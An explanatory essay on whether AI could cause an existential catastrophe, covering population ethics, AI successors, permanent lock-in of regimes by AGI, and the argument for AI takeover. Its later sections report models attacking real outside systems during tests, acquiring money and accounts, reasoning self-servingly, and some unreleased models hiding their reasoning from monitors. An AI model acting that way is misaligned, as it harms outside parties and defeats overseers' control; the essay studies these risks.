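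Not everyone who gives moral weight to future people thinks extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that those who put far more weight on suffering than on happiness are less likely to condemn it, and that some philosophers would welcome it because of the harm humans do to animals. Even they might regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

Some reasons for wanting humanity to continue do not depend on how many people will live. Extinction would leave long projects unfinished, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe or for lasting peace. It might also remove the only beings anywhere who can ask what is right and act on the answer. On the total view, a project matters only so far as it improves somebody's life, while on a person-affecting view it matters to the living people who care about it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that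 many people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to end.

Past generations may also have a claim, because many people made sacrifices for a future that extinction would cut off. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, criticises Kaczmarek and Beard's version of this argument. She thinks it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. A soldier who died to free a city in 1944 still helped to free it, even if humanity later goes extinct. The appeal to past sacrifices is therefore weaker than the appeal to people now alive.

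The total and person-affecting views give very different verdicts on the four futures.

| Future | Total view | Simple person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| AIs replace humans and flourish | Possibly no loss, or even a gain | Vast harm if living people die early, but perhaps none if they freely choose to have no children |
| AIs replace humans and feel nothing | Nearly everything lost, unless the AIs create other beings with good lives | Same as above |
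| Humans live in comfort but decide nothing | Depends on how many good lives there are | Bad for people who value having a say |
| Humans rule but settle for little | Most of the possible value lost | Perhaps no loss at all |

On both views, it would clearly be bad if unfeeling AIs killed everyone and created nobody else. Many warnings about superintelligence concern this case, so people can take them seriously without first settling population ethics.

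### AI successors

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, thinks people should welcome AI successors. In September 2025 he argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. His reasons were that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

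Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible, so Sutton also needs a reason to think it good. He ranks the arrival of designed minds alongside the formation of stars and the origin of life as a great stage in the history of the universe. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical.

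Patel accepted the four premises but did not share the optimism. He said that regarding AIs as family does not make them safe, because Nazis were human too and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

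Sutton's point about influence is weaker than it looks. Ordinary people may have little power over their governments, but they have sometimes overthrown those governments, and a permanent handover to AI would end that possibility. Sutton also told Patel that he wanted change to be voluntary, so his position excludes any takeover by force.

Other people go further and want to create successors deliberately. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, objected that AI could remain a tool. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that replacement would be heroic or inevitable. This may explain the idea's appeal, but it does not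 show that its supporters are wrong.

The case for AI successors is strongest if they are conscious, have good lives, and take over gradually with people's consent, while everyone now alive lives out a full life. It is much weaker if companies race to build systems they don't understand, because the successors might then feel nothing and the people they replaced would have had no choice.

### Potential and growth

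Torres had earlier made a different objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future should be a leading moral priority. Torres argues that when longtermists speak of humanity's "potential", they mean subjugating nature, maximising economic output, replacing humans with "posthumans" and filling space with enormous numbers of simulated people. If so, people who reject that ideal have no reason to regret its loss.

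Torres also fears that such a vast imagined future makes present suffering look trivial. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10^14 × 10^−8 = 10^6). Bostrom called a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

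The criticism is correct for some versions of the idea. Bostrom counts comfortable civilisations that never reach technological maturity as cases of permanent stagnation, and calling them catastrophes makes sense only if much of the future's value depends on further technology. The figure of 10^58 lives also depends on the assumptions that humanity will settle space and that digital people can have lives worth living. Doubting either assumption is a reason to give that number little weight.

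But a catastrophe could be existential even if humanity would never have settled space. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition leaves "value" open, so someone whose ideal is a stable population on a green Earth can use it too. Sagan's 500 trillion future people all live on Earth, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would prevent their lives as well as the settlement of other galaxies. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly argues that people can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human biology. Torres, who is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, still favours measures to prevent human extinction because extinction would bring suffering and early death.

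### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think that people who care about the long-term future concentrate too much on avoiding catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, from Flourishing, how good the future is if humanity survives. He imagines an 80% chance of surviving this century, followed by a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives would add 72% (80% × 90%), 36 times as much.

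A future could look wonderful and still fall far short of what was possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering among animals. That society might treat huge numbers of conscious digital beings as property, or let a few people claim nearly all the resources in space. Another society might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy or friendships. Whether that would be a triumph or a disaster depends on whether anything besides pleasure matters.

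Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the effects of such flaws multiply together. If a future's value were the product of six factors and it scored 70% on each, it would achieve only about 12% of the possible value (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12).

By their measure, a future is worth less than half as much as a near-best one if an even gamble between the near-best future and extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain. If the common-sense utopia falls below that mark, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to that utopia for certain. On a person-affecting view this would be appalling, because it would risk the lives of eight billion people mostly for the sake of people who need never exist. MacAskill does not say that people must always maximise value, and he accepts that special obligations to those alive today generally favour survival.

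The factor of 36 also compares only the sizes of the two problems and leaves out how easily each can be reduced. If the same effort could remove 10% of the risk of catastrophe but only 0.1% of the shortfall in flourishing, preventing catastrophe would still do more good. MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his view and claims only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar priority.

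Critics also doubt that anyone can identify the best future. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a response to a later essay by MacAskill, argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so no theorist can calculate it in advance. MacAskill partly agrees. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low and people with many moral views can still steer towards whatever turns out to be best. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked why society should aim for a near-perfect future it will probably miss instead of making steady improvements. Moorhouse told another reader that even a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known.

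Whether settling for such a future would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could still change course. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth 5. The expected value is 14.5. A decision that permanently fixed the future at 5 would destroy about two thirds of that value. This would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were a 50% loss, but not if it were 90%. If people lived in the same modest way but could still do better, they would not yet have lost that potential.

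## What would make a loss permanent

A disaster is existential only if people can never undo it. Extinction meets that condition almost by definition. A collapse of civilisation usually does not, because survivors can rebuild. Tyranny is the hardest case to judge, because past empires all fell sooner or later, but AI might remove many of the reasons they fell.

### Extinction

A population can recover from any disaster that leaves enough people to have children. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would kill off humanity within a generation, puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some inherited diseases as a result.

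If everyone died, no people would be left to rebuild. Only another intelligence could reverse the loss, such as an AI that had preserved human DNA and had both the means and a reason to use it.

Another civilisation might take humanity's place, though. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the odds would be better than even that another species would build a civilisation, because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. That leaves about a one in four chance that the region stays empty (50% × 50%). If the replacement civilisation were as good as a human one, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace humanity.

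Both figures are speculation, since human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth and nobody has found any aliens. They also fit extinction caused by AI less well than some other kinds. MacAskill expects an AI that killed everyone to go on building a growing civilisation of its own, which would leave little room for a successor species.

### Recovering from collapse

Rodriguez defines the collapse of civilisation as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, failing at the same time for more than six months. She considers three disasters and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

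| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors would first live on whatever was left in shops and warehouses. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects these supplies to keep some of them alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm and fish. Ignorance could still kill many people. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 well-equipped explorers, died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks at least 50 million of them could feed themselves after a collapse.

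The survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one group would miss others. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, at the same 99% risk each, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left worldwide.

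This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. That is roughly right for bad harvests, but it would be badly wrong if something were searching for survivors to kill. A hostile AI could do that, unlike a plague or a nuclear winter.

Survivors of a catastrophe would find it easier to stay alive than to rebuild civilization. In a separate draft, Rodriguez notes that farming began independently in several regions after the climate settled about 11,700 years ago, so people would probably invent it again. But the industrial revolution happened only once. Historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one, and with only one case, it is hard to tell how lucky Britain was. Her best guess is that the right conditions would arise about once in 10,000 years. Survivors would have fewer easily reached natural resources than their ancestors, but they could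 learn from the books, engines and scrap metal left behind. She estimates that they would regain modern technology in 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

To estimate the probability, she assumes that only a natural disaster could wipe people out in the meantime. The length of time the genus *Homo* has survived suggests a yearly risk of about 1 in 870,000, which gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports a lower estimate from her, about 90–97%, for a nuclear disaster that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people.

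Rodriguez warned when she published the draft that parts of it are probably wrong. She has since come to think permanent stagnation is more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Her calculation also leaves out new wars and weapons, so the upper figures are too confident.

The historical record is encouraging but mixed. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to trace 154 population downturns over 30,000 years. The median downturn lasted 98 years. Most ended with activity somewhat below its earlier level, though in about 40% of cases it had recovered to at least 90% of that level. Populations that experienced more frequent downturns tended to resist and recover from them better.

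Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through four crises between about AD 700 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans but left survivors with up to twice the resources they had before. Some historians think the resulting high wages encouraged the inventions behind the industrial revolution.

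Each of these societies had neighbours who could trade with the survivors, take them in or resettle their land. A global collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years and found that what mattered most was how fast a civilisation used up its resources and how much of its capacity it regained after each collapse. People can influence both beforehand, for instance by storing seeds and technical manuals.

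A collapse is therefore likely to be permanent only if something keeps preventing recovery. A plague eventually ends and a nuclear winter clears within about ten years, but a government or an AI working to keep people poor and powerless would not go away by itself.

### How long regimes last

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of falling every year. To last T years it has to get through each of them, so

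P(lasting T years) = (1 − h)^T

Even a small yearly risk of failure makes eventual failure nearly certain if it never shrinks. With h at 1%, for example, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Empires fit this formula well. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 of them and found an average lifetime of 298 years. Their lifetimes varied much as they would if every empire had a constant risk of about 0.34% of ending each year. The reigns of Chinese emperors follow the same pattern but end sooner. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that half of all reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 ended within about ten years, and that an emperor who had ruled for a long time was no safer than a new one.

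| Case | Yearly chance of ending | Even chance of lasting | Chance of 1,000 years | Chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperor's reign | 6.7% | 10 years | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Regime with a 1% yearly risk | 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Average empire | 0.34% | 207 years | 3.5% | Practically 0 |
| Average empire with 99% of its risk removed | 0.0034% | 21,000 years | 97% | Practically 0 |
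| Regime with an even chance of a million years | 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

The yearly risk in the last row is about 4,800 times lower than the average empire's. Such a regime would not have to last forever to outlast humanity, because something else could cause our extinction within a million years. If humanity also had a 1 in 870,000 chance of natural extinction each year, the regime would have about a 62% chance of outlasting it, compared with about 0.03% for the average empire.

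Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied a database of 324 premodern states and got a slightly different result from Ciliberti's. Washington State University reports that the risk of a state ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Either way, old states were no safer than young ones. In such data, "ending" can mean anything from a change of ruling elite to the loss of government and writing. Resilience notes that some states were so predatory that most of their subjects were better off after they fell.

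Regimes fall for several reasons, and the yearly risks roughly add together. If half of an empire's risk came from foreign invasion and AI removed the other half, the empire's half-life would only double, from 207 years to 414. To last a million years, a regime would have to make *every* common cause of collapse thousands of times rarer.

### How AI could remove the causes

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make a loss permanent. Summarising their argument, MacAskill imagines a single power that has become dominant, by whatever means, and wants to keep some constitution in force for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.

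The rulers' goals would have to survive unchanged. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy the texts exactly, but each generation interprets them differently. The numbers that make up an AGI can also be copied exactly, and they include the system that interprets the goals as well as the goals themselves. If three copies of a file each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, a computer that takes the majority value will be wrong there about three times in a trillion. If backups are kept at ten sites, each with a 1% yearly chance of destruction, losing all of them in the same year is almost impossible, again provided that the risks are independent. This part of the argument relies only on methods that computers already use to store data.

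An AGI that kept learning might gradually change its goals. To catch this, the regime could periodically reload the original version and have it examine its successors. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Reloading an old model is easy, but nobody knows whether its judgement would stay reliable for thousands of years.

Death has ended the rule of every past tyrant who wasn't removed some other way. Digital minds don't age, and MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might also stop people from ageing. Immortal human rulers remain speculation because nobody can yet upload a mind or stop ageing. But a regime would not need them if an AGI held its founding goals.

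Human rulers also depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rule with far fewer allies, and AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. Engineers are already trying to build robots that follow orders, but nobody has shown that an AI's loyalty can be made permanent.

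In the longer run, a dictatorship might not need surveillance. If the rulers could design the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of children, the whole population might sincerely approve of the regime. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubting their religion.

The remaining danger to such a regime is outside rivals. A world government would have none. MacAskill thinks one dominant country or alliance could well emerge in the decades after AGI, because even a small lead might grow quickly. New inventions would also stop upsetting the balance of power if society eventually discovered nearly everything it could.

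The same tools could protect a good constitution. MacAskill suggests that America's founders could end up shaping the very distant future if AGI enforces liberal institutions descended from theirs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp and lasting drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out, which need not involve tyranny. A locked-in society could still change a great deal within a narrow range.

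MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change the value of its future. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate comes from his personal judgement, not from a model.

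### When the risk falls over time

A regime could become permanent even if its yearly risk of losing power is not tiny at first. MacAskill describes a world government that can initially secure its power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 5% chance of falling in each stage. The first stage lasts ten years, so its yearly risk is about 0.5%, which is higher than the average empire's. But each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk keeps halving. Seventeen stages cover more than a million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.95^17, or about 42%.

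The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had built a permanent regime, and people might not notice it, as in a secret lock-in. It is much less clear that a real government could keep doubling its security. In the historical data, the risk of falling stayed constant or rose with age, so any steady decline in that risk would have to come from technologies that past rulers lacked.

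### Why a locked-in regime might still fall

The fall of past empires is the obvious evidence against permanent rule. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that long instability can end, but doesn't show that history works this way. His better argument is that past empires all had mortal rulers and human soldiers, so we can learn little from their fate about a regime with neither. However, Ciliberti infers from a simple model that large empires usually collapse after rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, which loyal police would not prevent. MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict and manage nearly all environmental dangers. He may be right about floods and epidemics, but nobody has built that technology.

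AI systems also drift and break. Error correction preserves an AGI's data but doesn't guarantee that it will keep behaving sensibly. A frozen system may misjudge situations its makers never imagined, while one that keeps learning may come to interpret its goals differently. Identical guards share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one might fool them all. Scattered human survivors are hard to wipe out because what kills one group may spare another, and a regime made of copies lacks much of that protection.

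The regime would also have to give its AGI the right goals, which developers cannot yet do reliably. If it failed, the AGI might overthrow the dictator it was meant to protect. The loss to humanity could still be permanent if the AGI then locked in goals of its own.

MacAskill argues that a loss could be permanent even if rival powers survived. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, several powers could hold theirs indefinitely, and he thinks this might happen if they settled different star systems. They might also sign a treaty and build it into the AIs that run their armies, provided each could inspect the others' systems well enough to trust them. A permanent advantage for defenders is speculative, since new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches.

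Finally, nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a long failure to recover does not by itself prove permanence, and they ask for an explanation of why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. Statistics alone could not provide that explanation. To be 95% confident from experience that a regime's yearly risk of falling was below 0.00007%, an observer would need more than four million years of such rule without a fall.

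Engineers face a smaller version of this problem with dams and nuclear reactors. They cannot watch one for 10,000 years before approving it, so they estimate how often each part fails and how the failures combine. This method is hard to apply to an AGI-run state, because good figures exist for data storage but not for the loyalty of the state's soldiers, the judgement of its enforcer or the strength of its rivals.

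## The argument that a superintelligence would take control from humanity

An AI could take control of the world without hating people or even being conscious. It would need great ability, a goal that its makers did not intend, and enough freedom to act on that goal. The usual argument that this could happen has six premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Some company or government will build one and give it the power to act.
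3. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. Most goals would give it a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
5. Humans would fail to stop it.
6. The loss of control would be permanent.

In this argument, a system has a "goal" if it keeps steering events towards some outcome and changes its methods when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Stockfish, the top chess program. If an opponent blocks its attack, Stockfish finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

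In the strong version of the argument, all six premises are close to certain unless AI development changes course. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lawfare's review quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the outcome they expect by default. They do not think alignment is impossible, but they worry that researchers may get only one try, as Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains.

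Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defends a moderate version of the argument, in which takeover is a serious possibility but not the expected result. This version applies even to systems short of full superintelligence, if they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and represent fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

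In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Some of the premises also have much more evidence behind them than others.

### Building a superintelligence

The human brain has limits that computers do not share. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and sends signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. Computers can use optical signals, which travel about a million times faster. Developers can also copy a program exactly and run it on a warehouse full of machines.

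In some fields, AI has overtaken human experts very quickly. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played better than any human after three days. The same may be happening in mathematics. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

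The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think of AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They hold that human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, so people will become more capable as AI improves. They also expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where computation alone gives programs an overwhelming lead. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than well-trained human teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

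They may be right about elections, which depend partly on chance. But an AI could be dangerous without excelling at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can already be hard to control if enough people use them or if the systems make important decisions. And better AI tools strengthen people only while the tools do what people intend, and the rest of the argument is about why they might not.

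### Giving it the power to act

Companies have strong reasons to build AI that pursues goals, because a system that can finish a long project alone is worth more than one that only answers questions. Competition adds to the pressure. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some uses on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI, which says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

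Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better model changes little until organisations put it to use, which takes a long time. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the delay has obvious drawbacks. They therefore think society will have many chances to limit AI's power as it spreads, even if AI learns to improve its own design, because most of the obstacles to adoption lie outside the AI.

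This is persuasive for hospitals, courts and power stations, but AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone else. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use two of its strongest models "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release one of them. So a model can gain influence over AI development long before the wider economy adapts to it. oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that would not mean AI is like earlier technologies.

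Developers can also hold back. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mills reports that by November people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to train new models at all. This premise is a prediction about human choices, so it could turn out false if enough people find the argument convincing.

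### Getting its goals wrong

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence would not necessarily choose good goals. In Bostrom's formulation, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

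The thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect bad goals, and its defenders point to how developers make AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training selects for good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar and fat because it led people to nourishing food, but once people invented junk food, the same taste started making them ill. Similarly, an AI might learn a goal that produces the behaviour its makers want in training but very different behaviour once it has new abilities and opportunities.

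The comparison with evolution has an obvious weakness, since developers can watch for bad results and correct them. Companies train today's models to be helpful, and the models mostly are. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that penalising visible attempts to gain power during training would do much to prevent such attempts.

MIRI replies that an AI's good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how it would behave with real power. Similarly, watching a politician use power in a board game wouldn't show whether they would abuse high office. An AI with bad goals would also do best to behave well until it had a real chance of taking over.

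This reply is right that helpfulness does not prove safety, but it makes the premise hard to test, because a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would behave the same way until it was too late. The reply also gives no reason to think that any particular model is pretending to be safe.

### Why most goals favour taking power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many of the same things are useful for achieving very different goals. A student who wants to become a doctor and one who wants to sail around the world can both use money and good health. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To that AI, a person in the way is an obstacle like any other. The ball is less likely to reach the top if someone switches the AI off or gives it a different goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Extra energy, money and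 computers would help with nearly any goal, and so would control over people who might interfere.

Carlsmith argues that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because an AI seeking control would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

Some philosophers object that power can be useful without being worth the cost of getting it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist correction. An invented case shows why. Suppose an AI has one job and a 90% chance of completing it under human control. Taking over the world would raise this to 99%, but if the attempt failed, people would switch the AI off. If p is the chance that a takeover succeeds, trying is better for the goal only when

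p × 0.99 > 0.90

The AI would need a better than 91% chance of success. Now suppose instead that its goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It would prove a million under human control, but a billion if it ran all the world's computers. The condition becomes

p × 1,000,000,000 > 1,000,000

and any chance of success above 0.1% is enough.

A limited goal therefore gives an AI much less reason to seize power than an open-ended one. An AI whose goal included leaving people in charge would fail at that goal by taking over. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to win almost any contest with humans, which would push p towards 100% and make a takeover attractive even for some limited goals. Developers also have no reliable way yet to give an AI any particular goal, including a limited one. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to worry about very capable systems with open-ended goals,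 but it does not show that nearly every goal leads to a takeover.

### How real models have behaved

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. The distinction matters because recent evidence is strong for misalignment but much weaker for power-seeking.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, which the company runs without the safeguards it puts on released models. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

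In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted this as the explanation.

Anthropic changed its view after later experiments, in which researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Making its surroundings look more real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof that they were real was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing.

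Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. It was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

These incidents are clear evidence of misalignment, since the models did serious things that nobody intended. Mythos 5 also gave a small example of instrumental convergence when it looked for money and set up an account as steps towards its task. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. A model that will do harm to finish a test is dangerous, but this behaviour falls far short of a plan to take control from humanity.

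The configuration error also cannot explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as severe. However, most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to cause one. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

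Biased reasoning has also become less common. Anthropic tested its models in 12 simulated scenarios and scored their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Its 2025 models had median scores between about 5 and 7, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each had a median of 1.

Two further results suggest that training makes a large difference. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight standard Claude models attacked in the simulation, but a version trained to be more willing to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. When Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises in accepting limits, its reasoning became less biased.

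Anthropic had left such exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Staff found the version without them more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results looked like ordinary variation at the time. The company now calls the decision a mistake. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because the behaviour was at least partly correctable, but a company that took alignment seriously still chose the version with the worse alignment results.

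All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own products, though the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents. The improvement is evidence against the view that training cannot make models safer. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and more capable models may be better at recognising tests.

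OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they have not released. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates over these models to Mills, whose report appeared on Axios in November 2026. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the most powerful ones. Sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

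OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage.

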